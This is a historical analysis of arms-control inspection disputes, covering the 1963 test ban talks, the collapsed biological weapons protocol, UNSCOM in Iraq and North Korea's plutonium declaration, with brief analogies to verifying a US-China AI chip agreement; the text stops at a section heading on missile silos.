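Formal negotiations between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened in October 1958. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told his Soviet counterpart, Semyon Tsarapkin, that recent tests in Nevada had weakened confidence in the Geneva network. American seismologists now thought the network could reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that between 700 and 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China.

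Only two of the eight underground shots in the Nevada series had produced useful seismic data. The Soviet side at first refused to discuss the data because the seismometers were not the model that the experts had specified. Later in 1959 it made the stronger argument that the Americans had made the explosions look smaller by including readings from the "shadow zone" in their averages. In this zone, between about 1,000 and 2,000 kilometres from an event, seismic signals are weak because a layer deep in the Earth spreads them out. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, making an explosion look smaller also increased the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for it. The scientists divided along national lines and could not agree on a joint statement.

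Romney's estimates turned out to be far too pessimistic. According to Richards and Zavales, seismologists knew by the early 1970s that almost no earthquakes in the Soviet Union or China were indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. Romney had overestimated the number of earthquakes and underestimated what a network could detect. He had also used a formula relating an explosion's yield Y, in kilotons, to its seismic magnitude m that later data did not support:

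m = 3.9 + (2/3) log₁₀ Y

In February 1960 Washington proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75, or about 19 kilotons by the formula used at the time. Later measurements in Nevada gave m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, where m is magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons, so the threshold there was really about 10 kilotons. At the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan the relation was m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y, which put the threshold at about 2.5 kilotons. The Soviet Union accepted the threshold in March 1960 without knowing that it would have limited Soviet tests to about a quarter of the size of American ones. A compute threshold could be similarly unequal if one country's algorithms got more capability out of each operation.

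### Muffling an explosion

In early 1959 Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, suggested that a state could hide a nuclear test by exploding the device in a very large underground cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. In an ordinary underground test, the blast crushes and permanently deforms the surrounding rock. If the cavity is big enough, the pressure on its walls stays low and the rock springs back, so much less energy travels outwards as seismic waves.

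A White House panel under the geophysicist Lloyd Berkner examined the idea that March. The report enclosed with *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian* calculated that, in theory, a cavity could make the distant signal about 700 times smaller. A network that could detect five kilotons might then miss a test of 3.5 megatons. A denser network, with stations 170 kilometres apart, would reduce the factor to about 350, so a 350-kiloton explosion would look like one kiloton. The panel's general conclusion was more cautious, describing a reduction "by a factor of ten or more".

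The practical difficulties were considerable. The panel estimated that a one-kiloton test would need a spherical cavity 66 metres across. Volume must grow in proportion to yield, so a 350-kiloton test would need one about 465 metres across. One way to make such a cavity was to dissolve the salt in an underground salt dome, at a cost of about $1 million per kiloton. The panel admitted that it was "entirely ignorant" of how often rock contains cracks, which could spoil the effect. Small chemical explosions in 1959 and 1960 supported the theory, though the American ones showed a smaller reduction than Latter had predicted. The United States did not measure the effect with a nuclear device until December 1966, in a Mississippi salt cavity, long after the test ban negotiations had ended.

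When the Americans formally presented the theory in Geneva, the Soviet delegates asked why a country that wanted an agreement would spend money on ways to evade one. Hans Bethe, a physicist who favoured a test ban and helped present the theory, later said the Soviets had seemed stunned that anyone thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. The West needed to know how a treaty could be evaded, but to the Soviets its research looked like evidence of bad faith.

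### From twenty inspections to seven

If instruments left some events unidentified, the parties had to decide how many of those events inspectors would visit. The figures below come from Richards and Zavales, Burr and Montford, and *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963), a letter by the American negotiator Arthur Dean. The last row comes from a letter to Khrushchev from President Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan.

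| Date | American demand (visits a year to the Soviet Union) | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–59 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No quota offered |
| 1961 to mid-1962 | 12 to 20 | Three, then none from November 1961 |
| November 1962 | 8 to 10 | Two or three |
| April 1963 | 7 | Three |

American officials said that science determined their numbers. An undated Eisenhower Library document, posted online by the human rights organisation ICAAD, rejects any quota based on a "purely political decision". But the calculation behind the quota kept changing. In 1960 the American side reached a quota of 20 by taking 30 per cent of unidentified events under a treaty with a magnitude threshold. By 1962 it was taking one event in five. Dean told the Soviet side that this meant 12 visits if there were 60 such events a year, as Soviet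 scientists estimated, and up to 20 if there were more, as American scientists estimated.

The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin* records how American and Soviet negotiators argued over the number of inspections in 1963. William Foster, who ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), presented the American cuts as a concession made possible by better instruments. Nikolai Fedorenko, the Soviet representative at the United Nations, replied that if Washington could halve its figure, the original must have had no foundation. Foster also acknowledged that "political judgments of course came into play". He complained that Moscow had not gone above three inspections since 1959, while Fedorenko measured progress from November 1961, when the last Soviet draft treaty had offered none.

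The chance of catching a secret test would have depended on the number of visits, and it can be roughly estimated for the figures in dispute. If 60 events a year were unidentified and five of them were secret tests, inspectors who chose events at random and recognised any test they visited would have about a 23 per cent chance of catching at least one test with three visits, and about a 47 per cent chance with seven. They would do better if they could pick out the most suspicious events. Seven visits would have been a stronger deterrent than three, but there was no seismological basis for deciding what chance of detection was adequate.

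### The misunderstanding

In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two or three inspections a year. He seems to have thought this would settle the matter. Kennedy replied that the United States needed eight to ten, down from the 12 to 20 it had wanted before. In February 1963 the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said the previous autumn that Washington would accept three.

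Dean denied this. In his account, Kuznetsov asked him in late October whether two or three inspections would do, and he replied "emphatically no", but added that Washington would be reasonable once the Soviet Union accepted compulsory inspection. When they met in early November, Kuznetsov reminded Dean that he had spoken of a "small" number. Dean then named eight to ten, and Kuznetsov said that in that case there could be no agreement.

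Another version blamed Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The American editor Norman Cousins saw Khrushchev in Moscow that December and afterwards reported a conversation with a Soviet official named Zhukov. Zhukov claimed Wiesner had told him two or three inspections would be enough, and said Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked" when Kennedy refused. Secretary of State Dean Rusk recorded what Cousins told him in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor of the Saturday Review*, so the evidence is third-hand.

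Dean wrote his letter after the dispute had become public, and he had reason to defend himself. But a State Department official had been with him at the November meeting, so he probably did not invent his account. His letter also shows how an honest misunderstanding could have arisen. He had deliberately avoided giving a number until the November meeting, so the Soviet side had to guess what "small" and "reasonable" meant. It is unclear why Khrushchev still expected three to be enough in December, a month after Kuznetsov had heard a higher figure. The Soviet leaders may have taken that figure for an opening bid.

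Khrushchev also had a lot at stake in the offer. In *The improbable triumvirate Khrushchev, Kennedy, and Pope John*, Cousins (1971) recalls that the playwright Alexander Korneitchuk, a friend of Khrushchev's, told him some people in Moscow were waiting to see whether the withdrawal from Cuba would lead to agreements with Washington. If Khrushchev had told his colleagues that three inspections would secure a treaty, raising the number would have meant admitting that he had been wrong.

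### Area, procedure and team membership

American and Soviet negotiators held ten private meetings in January 1963, and British diplomats joined them partway through. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the talks says the two sides exchanged some technical information, including a Soviet list of 73 seismic stations, before Moscow ended the meetings on 31 January. They still disagreed about the number of automatic seismic stations (sealed instruments that would supplement each country's own). Moscow offered three, while Washington wanted closer to ten. The rules for on-site inspections were even less settled.

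Instruments locate an event only approximately, so inspectors would have to search the surrounding area. In 1961 the United States proposed an area of 200 or 500 square kilometres, assuming 19 well-equipped international stations inside the Soviet Union. By 1963 it was willing to accept fewer stations, but this made locations less precise, so it wanted 700 to 800 square kilometres, a circle about 15 kilometres in radius. The Soviet Union sought to keep the number of stations low to limit the foreign presence, but this would have exposed more of its territory on each visit.

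Foster proposed that inspectors search this area from low-flying aircraft and on the ground, and drill if necessary. The host could send observers and negotiate special arrangements for sensitive sites, but it could not refuse a visit until the quota of visits ran out. Under one American formula, half the team visiting the Soviet Union would be American or British, including its leader, and the other half would come from uncommitted countries. Under another, an international official would choose the team and exclude citizens of the host country. Foster noted that Moscow had not responded to any of these proposals.

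The two governments also disagreed about which question to settle first. Kennedy and Macmillan called this an impasse in a letter sent in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963). Khrushchev thought everything else would be easy once they had agreed on a number of inspections. The Western leaders did not think they could agree on a number until they knew what an inspection would involve. Their concern was reasonable, because if inspectors recognised a test on only 40 per cent of their visits, seven visits would be worth no more than three perfect ones. But discussing the rules first would have required Moscow to reveal how much access it could tolerate before it knew how often it would have to grant it.

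Foster and Dean argued that inspectors with three visits a year would have to save one until near the end of the year, because the quota would no longer deter violations once it was used up. Kennedy and Macmillan suggested a quota covering several years, which inspectors could use more flexibly.

### Why the treaty left out underground tests

The United States had proposed a narrower ban in 1959, 1961 and 1962, covering the atmosphere, the sea and, in the later versions, outer space, where each side could detect tests without entering the other's territory. Until the late spring of 1963, Khrushchev rejected any version that left underground testing legal. Relations then improved, helped by a conciliatory speech from Kennedy in June, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on the text of a three-environment ban by late July. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, an official ACDA history, attributes the failure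 to ban all tests to the dispute over on-site inspection, which Washington considered necessary and Moscow did not.

The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Over the next three decades the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

### Technology, espionage or domestic politics

The technical uncertainty in 1963 was real, because seismologists had recorded few underground explosions and still relied almost entirely on the first waves to arrive. Richards and Zavales argue that seismic methods nevertheless reached the capability Washington wanted by the late 1960s, and that the network proposed in 1958 would have done about ten times better. Officials in 1963 could not have known this, but they knew that site visits could resolve doubtful cases. Seismology therefore explains why Washington asked for inspections, but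 not why Moscow would accept only three or why Washington insisted on seven.

Soviet fear of espionage explains the resistance better. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A secret 1963 paper for ACDA, cited by Coe and Vaynman, concluded that Moscow mainly feared that access would give the United States more targets for an attack on Soviet nuclear forces, and worried less about having a foreign authority on Soviet soil that it did not control. Soviet leaders had some grounds for suspicion. In 1951 the CIA expected inspectors to pick up general information unrelated to the agreement, and thought the United States would gain more of it because Soviet society was so closed. But the CIA's overall conclusions were mixed, and it expected the Soviet Union to "gain heavily" from detailed inspection of atomic research.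 Eisenhower saw inspection partly as a way to open Soviet society to outside observers. In May 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, just before a summit at which the two sides might have settled the size of the quota.

Kennedy does not seem to have grasped how seriously Moscow took this danger. He told Khrushchev that he was not sure he fully understood why inspections caused such difficulty, and he promised not to let them serve other purposes. As in Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq, the monitoring side underestimated the harm that access would do to the other side.

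Fear of espionage does not easily explain why Moscow would accept three inspections but not seven. Three inspections of 750 square kilometres each would have covered about 0.01 per cent of Soviet territory, and seven about 0.02 per cent. Inspectors could have gone only to the site of an unidentified seismic event. A government that feared any foreign inspector would probably have offered none, as Moscow did in late 1961. Khrushchev may have decided that a treaty was worth a small, fixed risk, or he may have expected to make the visits harmless when the two sides negotiated the rules.

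Nancy Gallagher, a political scientist at the University of Maryland, emphasises domestic politics. Daley summarises her history of nuclear verification as showing that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as adequate verification. Scientists can estimate what instruments will miss, but political actors decide how much of that risk to accept. In the case of cavity decoupling, opponents of a test ban could point to the assumptions most favourable to hiding a test, while supporters stressed the difficulty of digging the cavity and the consequences of being caught. Both sides could find support in Berkner's report, with its factors of 10 and 700.

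Gallagher adds that opponents of arms control often justify political objections with technical claims that nobody can disprove. They can then insist on verification that the other country is bound to refuse. The test ban debate provides evidence of this. Christian Herter, who became Eisenhower's secretary of state in 1959, would accept an imperfect system that still discouraged cheating, but conservative Republicans in the Senate demanded an ironclad one. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, argued that only an energetic testing programme "in all environments" could give the United States superiority in nuclear weapons technology, an objection that applies to any test ban, even one with perfect verification.

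Coe and Vaynman's reply is that the risk to secrets ruled out inspections thorough enough to satisfy the sceptics. This explains the opposition of senators who sincerely worried about cheating, but not that of the Joint Chiefs, who would have lost their testing programme however many inspectors went to Siberia. Gallagher's explanation therefore seems stronger on the American side. Fear of espionage explains more of Moscow's position, though the evidence there is much thinner and comes largely from American documents and Khrushchev's memoirs.

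### If they had agreed on a number

Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on how to conduct them. Even if Khrushchev had raised his offer to five, the negotiators would still have needed rules on the search area, the procedure and the teams, and in January the Soviet side had not responded to the American proposals on these. After the talks failed, Khrushchev told the British ambassador that the scientists who favoured inspection merely worked for the American and British governments, which he accused of "seeking to introduce spies into USSR".

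Agreement on the number of inspections might have made the remaining issues easier to settle. Khrushchev would have had the success he needed after the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy wanted a comprehensive ban to slow the spread of nuclear weapons, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued that the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. Moscow might well have accepted some form of inspection under those conditions.

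The US Senate would probably have been the greater obstacle, because a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Members of Congress were questioning whether the US position was sound even while Washington was holding out for more inspections than Moscow would allow, and a compromise at five would have increased their doubts. Senator Hubert Humphrey, a supporter of the test ban, acknowledged those doubts when he opened the Foreign Relations Committee's hearing with Rusk in early 1963.

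In September 1963 the Senate approved the limited treaty by 80 votes to 19. A comprehensive treaty could have lost 14 of those 80 votes and still passed, but it would have lacked the support of the Joint Chiefs. Burr and Montford think the Chiefs' opposition in Senate hearings would have doomed it. The Chiefs endorsed the limited treaty that August after the White House agreed to their conditions, which included continued nuclear testing. Kennedy could not have offered them continued testing in return for supporting a comprehensive ban.

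## Inspection disputes over biological weapons, Iraq and North Korea

The test ban negotiators of 1963 argued over inspections that never took place. In Iraq, UN inspectors worked for more than seven years, and some of what Moscow had feared from foreign inspectors happened there. Governments also disagreed over inspection in the talks on biological weapons, which collapsed in 2001, and in the talks on North Korea's plutonium, which stalled in 2008. The disputes over Iraq, biological weapons and North Korea differ in what inspectors had to establish, what access they wanted and what the inspected side feared exposing.

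### Vaccines and weapons from the same equipment

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first treaty to ban a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspectors. A government that suspects a violation can consult the accused state or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia and China each have a veto. In 1995 the member states began negotiating a protocol, a supplementary agreement that would add ways to check compliance.

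Inspectors would have had to judge what a laboratory's work was for, because the convention lets states keep dangerous microbes in types and quantities that have a peaceful justification. To make many vaccines, a company grows microbes in a fermenter, harvests and purifies them, and then kills or weakens them. A weapons programme can use the same equipment for every step but the last. Ward (2004), who was deputy head of the American delegation for most of the talks, writes in *The BWC Protocol* that the equipment might fill only one room and that a few kilograms of agent could sicken or kill many thousands of people. Ward adds that a state would not need a stockpile, because it could take over a legitimate factory and grow starter cultures into substantial quantities within days. An inspector who found only vaccine at the factory would therefore know little about what it could be making a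 week later.

The chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, contrasted biological weapons with chemical weapons in a statement reproduced in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001). The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them at a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant is therefore suspicious in itself. He put the number of potentially relevant biological facilities in the United States alone in the thousands, if not tens of thousands.

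### What the draft protocol proposed

In March 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Toth, offered a compromise text. *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (Pearson, Dando and Sims, 2001) compared the text with the convention's existing provisions.

| Task | Convention alone | With the protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Learning what a state is doing | Voluntary reports, often missing or patchy | Compulsory declarations |
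| Checking declarations | Nothing | Analysis, and visits to declared sites chosen at random |
| Clearing up doubts about a declaration | Nothing | Letters, then a meeting, then possibly a visit |
| Looking into a suspect facility | Nothing | An investigation at the facility |
| Looking into suspected use of a weapon | A UN investigation, if the state concerned invites one | An investigation in the affected area |

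The negotiators' mandate, quoted in Dando and Whitby (2025), called for measures that would cover all relevant facilities and be "as non-intrusive as possible". These aims were hard to combine in biology. The draft required declarations only for certain categories, such as biodefence programmes and work with listed microbes, and Pearson and colleagues expected a typical developed country to declare only tens of sites. Mahley's much larger figure includes every site that a government could convert to weapons work.

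### Why the United States rejected it

On 25 July 2001 Mahley announced that the United States could not support Toth's text, even with changes. More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had just endorsed it as the basis for a final agreement.

Mahley thought the protocol would do almost nothing to deter a violator. Suppose a country has 10,000 sites capable of weapons work, declares 50 of them and receives five visits a year (these figures are invented). Inspectors would see one site in 2,000 each year, and the government could hide a secret programme in any of the 9,950 undeclared sites. Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries with the largest biological industries, which he considered the least likely to be building weapons.

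Mahley did not think stricter inspection would help. American officials had considered the most intrusive visits physically possible and concluded that even these would not provide accurate or complete information. Coe and Vaynman, by contrast, assume in their model that enough access can make detection as reliable as the parties need. If Mahley was right, an agreement to inspect biological facilities would be at risk of failing even if inspectors never leaked a secret.

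Mahley expected inspections to expose trade secrets as well. A factory's capacity indicates the size of its market and its potential profit, and the arrangement of its equipment can show a competitor how to produce more cheaply. The draft let companies withhold this information, much as managed access does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. But a biotechnology company would have had to hide a great deal, and inspectors might still have inferred what was hidden. Mahley also worried that hiding things would look suspicious. A hostile government or a competitor could make an unfounded accusation, and the company could refute it only by revealing the secret.

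The US government had a similar problem with biodefence. It had the most extensive programme of any participant, so it had the most to lose from disclosure. Complete declarations would have exposed sensitive work, but narrower ones would have made it easier for a violator to hide a weapons programme.

The dispute over export controls had little to do with inspection. Western governments coordinate their restrictions on dual-use biological equipment through the Australia Group, an informal body. China, Iran, India and Pakistan led an effort to replace these national decisions with binding common rules. As Ward describes the proposal, a supplier would have had to grant a licence whenever the buyer's government promised peaceful use. A panel of experts could overrule a refusal unless the supplier showed that the buyer was violating the convention, which would usually mean revealing secret intelligence.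 Washington would not accept any weakening of its export controls.

Pearson and colleagues call the American reasoning illogical. Because the negotiators' mandate was to strengthen the convention and did not mention uncovering illicit activity, Pearson and colleagues compare the protocol with the convention alone. On that comparison, the protocol adds something in every row of the table. They also point out that the United States had proposed short-notice visits in 1994 but had often asked for weaker provisions since. The United States had therefore helped to weaken the text that it was criticizing as too weak by 2001.

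Ward's account explains some of this inconsistency. American officials had disagreed since 1995 over whether the chemical treaty was a good model, and the Clinton administration never thought a protocol could verify compliance. It hoped that more openness would deter some violations. Compulsory declarations and a way to investigate suspect facilities would have been a real gain by that standard. Comparing the protocol with the convention alone is the fairer test, but it does not settle whether the gain was worth the risk to secrets, and Mahley estimated neither.

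The protocol would probably have failed even with American support, because every participant had to agree to the final text. Russia, which Ward suspects of protecting an illicit programme, wanted inspectors to presume that a facility was complying if it held less than set quantities of microbes. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks. Moscow had blamed tainted meat for the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, near an illicit Soviet weapons facility, and such an investigation might have exposed the cause. Pakistan wanted a right to refuse investigations on national security grounds. In May 2001 China, Pakistan, Iran and others declared that "wide differences" remained and asked to return to the earlier draft.

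Ward had an interest in spreading the blame, but he cites negotiating papers, with their dates, for most of these positions. The governments that endorsed Toth's text as a basis had not agreed to sign it, but the American refusal ended any chance of finding out whether the other governments would compromise. Whitehair and Brugger reported in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks collapsed that summer. The convention still has no standing verification system.

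### Iraq's palaces and security offices

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles, under inspection terms that Iraq did not negotiate. The Arms Control Association explains that Resolution 687 put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to fully declare its weapons programmes and accept whatever monitoring the inspectors considered necessary. The Council would lift economic sanctions only if Iraq complied, and could authorise force if it resisted. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) carried out most of the inspections, while the International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear programme.

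The inspectors had to establish that nothing was left, and Iraq made this much harder. It secretly destroyed its weapons in the summer of 1991, according to *Cheater's Dilemma*, a Belfer Center seminar announcement. Inspectors had not watched the destruction, so they later had to reconstruct what had happened. Iraq also hid most of its biological programme until 1995, when inspectors discovered it after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected following a family quarrel.

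UNSCOM eventually monitored more than 300 sites with cameras and other equipment. It also sought access to Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office. As Coe and Vaynman explain, the palaces were numerous and large enough to hide serious weapons work, but Saddam also lived in them, and a visitor could learn how his guards protected him. The Special Security Office was responsible both for concealing the weapons programmes and for keeping Saddam alive, so what its staff knew would have been useful to inspectors and to anyone planning a coup.

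The danger to Saddam was real, because the United States was secretly helping his domestic opponents try to overthrow him. Captured recordings show senior Iraqi officials discussing whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would threaten the regime. Almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed were to palaces, security offices or similar sites.

### Espionage through the inspections

American intelligence used the inspections in at least two ways, one of which UNSCOM's leaders knew about. In the mid-1990s, UNSCOM inspectors began intercepting the radio traffic of the Iraqi units that hid weapons material. TIME reported that Scott Ritter, a leading inspector, persuaded Israeli intelligence to supply the scanners, which inspectors at first carried in backpacks. The same Iraqi units guarded Saddam, so the intercepts also covered his innermost security forces. American and UN officials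 described this monitoring to Lippman and Gellman for *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (1999), and the US government confirmed it in January 1999.

The other operation was hidden from UNSCOM, according to Gellman (1999). Until 1996, inspectors drove to distant sites to collect tapes from their cameras. UNSCOM then began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. American technicians built the stations, and Gellman's sources said the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas inside. The antennas picked up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages had little to do with banned weapons, and one inspector said UNSCOM had no interest in an Iraqi army corps's troop rotation policy.

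The evidence for this second operation is weaker. Gellman relied on classified documents and unnamed officials. Rolf Ekeus, who had led UNSCOM when the relays went up, doubted the story because Iraqi counterintelligence was "dismantling these stations all the time" and should have found anything that did not belong. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. A White House spokesman told CBS News (*Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*) that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not say whether UNSCOM had known.

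Gellman's sources said that officials had considered the risk of discrediting international inspection but went ahead because the stakes in Iraq were high and they thought discovery unlikely. Former inspectors told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that intercepts and other data gathered during the inspections also helped American and British forces choose targets when they bombed Iraq in December 1998. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, this would mean that the monitor used inspections to improve its prospects in a conflict that it then started.

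UNSCOM's staff left Iraq just before the bombing, and Iraq refused to let them return. In March 1999, a UN panel concluded that the bulk of Iraq's banned programmes no longer existed, but that "critical gaps" remained in the evidence, especially on biological weapons. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* reports that the panel proposed more intrusive monitoring than before. The panel also wanted UN employees to replace experts on loan from governments wherever possible. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under Hans Blix, who had promised not to assist any intelligence agency. They were still working in March 2003, when the United States decided to invade and they had to leave.

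### How obstruction became evidence of weapons

The American-led Iraq Survey Group searched Iraq after the invasion and found that the country had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but that Saddam planned to resume them once sanctions ended. Senior American officials had interpreted his resistance to inspections as a sign that he was hiding weapons, although some intelligence analysts had suggested that he might also be protecting his regime.

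The intelligence agencies had almost no direct evidence of continuing programmes. Coe and Vaynman note that the agencies' assessments in 1997, 1999 and 2002 rested almost entirely on presumption. Analysts did not expect to see much because Iraq was so good at concealment, so finding nothing hardly reduced their suspicion.

What an analyst should conclude from Iraqi obstruction depends heavily on his starting point, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he thinks it equally likely that Iraq has weapons or has none, and expects obstruction with 90 per cent probability if it has them and 10 per cent if it has none. When Iraq obstructs, he should become 90 per cent confident that it has weapons. If he realises that a disarmed Iraq would obstruct 80 per cent of the time to protect Saddam, his confidence should rise only to 53 per cent. But an analyst who remembered the hidden biological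 programme might have started at 80 per cent, and would end at 82 per cent even with a correct understanding of Saddam's fears.

American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspections, but many people would have suspected Iraq anyway because of what it had hidden before 1995. Better knowledge of Saddam's fears should have made officials less certain, though it might not have changed their best guess.

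Coe and Vaynman go further and argue that if inspections had not put the regime at risk, Iraq would have had no reason to refuse even the most intrusive ones, and the war would not have happened. This seems too confident. According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), Iraq's leaders expected sanctions to continue whether they revealed more about their past programmes or kept denying them. Making inspections safer for the regime would not have changed that expectation. The leaders also struggled to control their subordinates. In August 1995 Saddam ordered full cooperation, yet Iraqi officials went on behaving as if they had something to hide.

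### North Korea and the dispute over sampling

North Korea also refused inspectors part of what they asked for. It had joined the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea in the Six-Party Talks, which began in 2003. In 2007, a year after its first nuclear test, it agreed to disable its main nuclear facilities at Yongbyon and declare its nuclear programmes. In return, it would receive energy aid, and Washington would begin removing it from the US list of state sponsors of terrorism. In June 2008 it declared just under 40 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs.

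The other governments had to establish whether this figure was right. North Korea had handed over about 18,000 pages of operating records, but a state can falsify records more easily than physical samples. Neutrons from a reactor's fuel gradually alter impurities in the graphite around it, so analysts can use graphite samples to estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime. Samples of nuclear waste can show when a state separated plutonium from spent fuel.

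North Korea had already learned what samples could reveal. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008 American analysts reportedly found traces of highly enriched uranium on North Korea's operating records, although North Korea denied having an enrichment programme.

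In July 2008 the six governments agreed that verification would include site visits, document reviews and interviews with technical staff. Washington also wanted sampling and access to undeclared sites. It delayed taking North Korea off the terrorism list while the dispute continued, and in August North Korea stopped disabling Yongbyon. In October the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, went to Pyongyang. The State Department then announced that North Korea had accepted sampling and, by mutual consent, visits to undeclared sites. It also removed North Korea from the list.

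Part of this understanding was oral. In November North Korea said that it had agreed in writing only to site visits, documents and interviews. Negotiators met in Beijing in December to settle a written protocol, but North Korea would not accept sampling in the text, and the talks stalled. The following April, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea quit the talks and expelled the remaining inspectors, and in May it tested another bomb.

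The dispute resembles the one over what Dean had told Kuznetsov in private in 1962. In 2008, however, Washington had already carried out its side of the deal by the time the disagreement became public.

North Korea may have refused sampling because its declaration was false. In 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant, which suggests that it had been hiding work on uranium for some time. But it may also have wanted to keep the samples for later bargaining, since it was still waiting for energy aid and a single graphite sample would have permanently revealed the reactor's history. It called sampling an infringement of its sovereignty and a matter for a later stage of the talks, which is consistent with either explanation. Iraq had resisted inspectors when it no longer had weapons, while North Korea resisted them when it had an arsenal and probably a second way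 to make nuclear weapons. An outsider could not have told from the refusals alone which country was armed.

### What carries over to two great powers

The United States and China cannot compel each other to accept inspections the way Iraq was compelled. Iraq had lost a war, could not lawfully refuse inspectors and had no right to inspect anyone in return. State Department spokesman James Rubin said in 1999 that Iraq set no precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. Under the reference agreement, neither government could place the burden of proof on the other alone, and either could respond to a refusal by closing its own sites.

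North Korea walked out of talks with five other governments, but it was small and poor, and they could offer it fuel, trade and diplomatic recognition. No group of outside powers could put comparable pressure on the United States or China, or offer either of them enough to allow sampling it did not want.

The concern that a monitoring device might do more than its stated job also applies to AI chips. The antennas in Iraq were reportedly inside equipment that everyone had agreed to install for a purpose that everyone understood. A device that recorded the activity of AI chips would be much closer to valuable information than a camera relay on a hilltop. Ekeus's objection suggests letting the host take the equipment apart as a safeguard. But if Gellman's sources were right, Iraqi technicians had that opportunity and missed the antennas. China and the United States have far better engineers,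 both for searching equipment and for hiding things in it.

Great powers also risk misreading a refusal to allow inspection, particularly at data centres that also do military work. Any earlier concealment by either side would strongly affect how the other interpreted a refusal.

The biological weapons talks are the closest of these precedents. No government was being forced to accept inspection, and the United States was among those that feared it, partly on behalf of its companies. China also took part, and asked for weaker investigations and an end to export controls that it considered discriminatory. It might well ask for an end to US export controls on AI chips too. However, Daley ranks large AI clusters as easier for an outsider to monitor than biotechnology, though harder than missile silos. Mahley's complaint that inspectors could not even list the places to look would therefore be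 a weaker objection to an AI agreement, at least while the largest training runs still need large clusters.

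## How agreements were reached

Governments that distrusted each other have sometimes agreed on limits and kept them for years. The naval powers capped their battleships in 1922, and in 1988 American inspectors moved in beside a Soviet missile factory. These successes help test the explanations for failure, because whatever blocked the test ban or the biological weapons protocol should have been weaker or absent when talks succeeded.

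### Battleships

Between the world wars, the great powers discussed limits on ships, armies and aircraft, but agreed only on ships. The Washington treaty of 1922 and the London treaty of 1930 capped the size, total tonnage and gun calibre of large warships but did not provide for inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and journalists would hear of a new one long before it was finished. Coe and Vaynman quote the British Admiralty's view that inspecting the number of ships or the size of their guns was "clearly unnecessary". A navy could have slightly exceeded its tonnage limit without anyone noticing, but the Admiralty thought a small excess hardly mattered and expected to detect a large one.

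Aircraft and armies were harder to limit. A factory that made civilian aircraft could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could quickly call up large numbers of men. Inspectors could probably have checked such limits, because Allied officials had closely supervised German disarmament after the war and even the French admitted it had worked. France wanted inspections in any agreement on land or air forces.

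Britain refused, largely because inspectors would have discovered that some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". Under the Locarno treaty of 1925, Britain had promised to defend France against a German attack. If French inspectors had seen the British stocks, France might have concluded that the promise was worthless. Inspection can therefore do harm by revealing weakness to a friendly government as well as to a rival. The United States had the more conventional worry that Japan would learn too much about American defences in the Philippines.

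Another possible explanation is that governments wanted to limit offensive weapons and keep defensive ones. Coe and Vaynman found little support for this in the conference transcripts and internal papers they read. States discussed the distinction, but each tended to describe the weapons it relied on most as defensive.

The treaties held down spending on large warships for more than a decade, while other kinds of arming continued. They collapsed in the 1930s after political changes in Japan and Germany, not because monitoring had failed.

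### Missile silos

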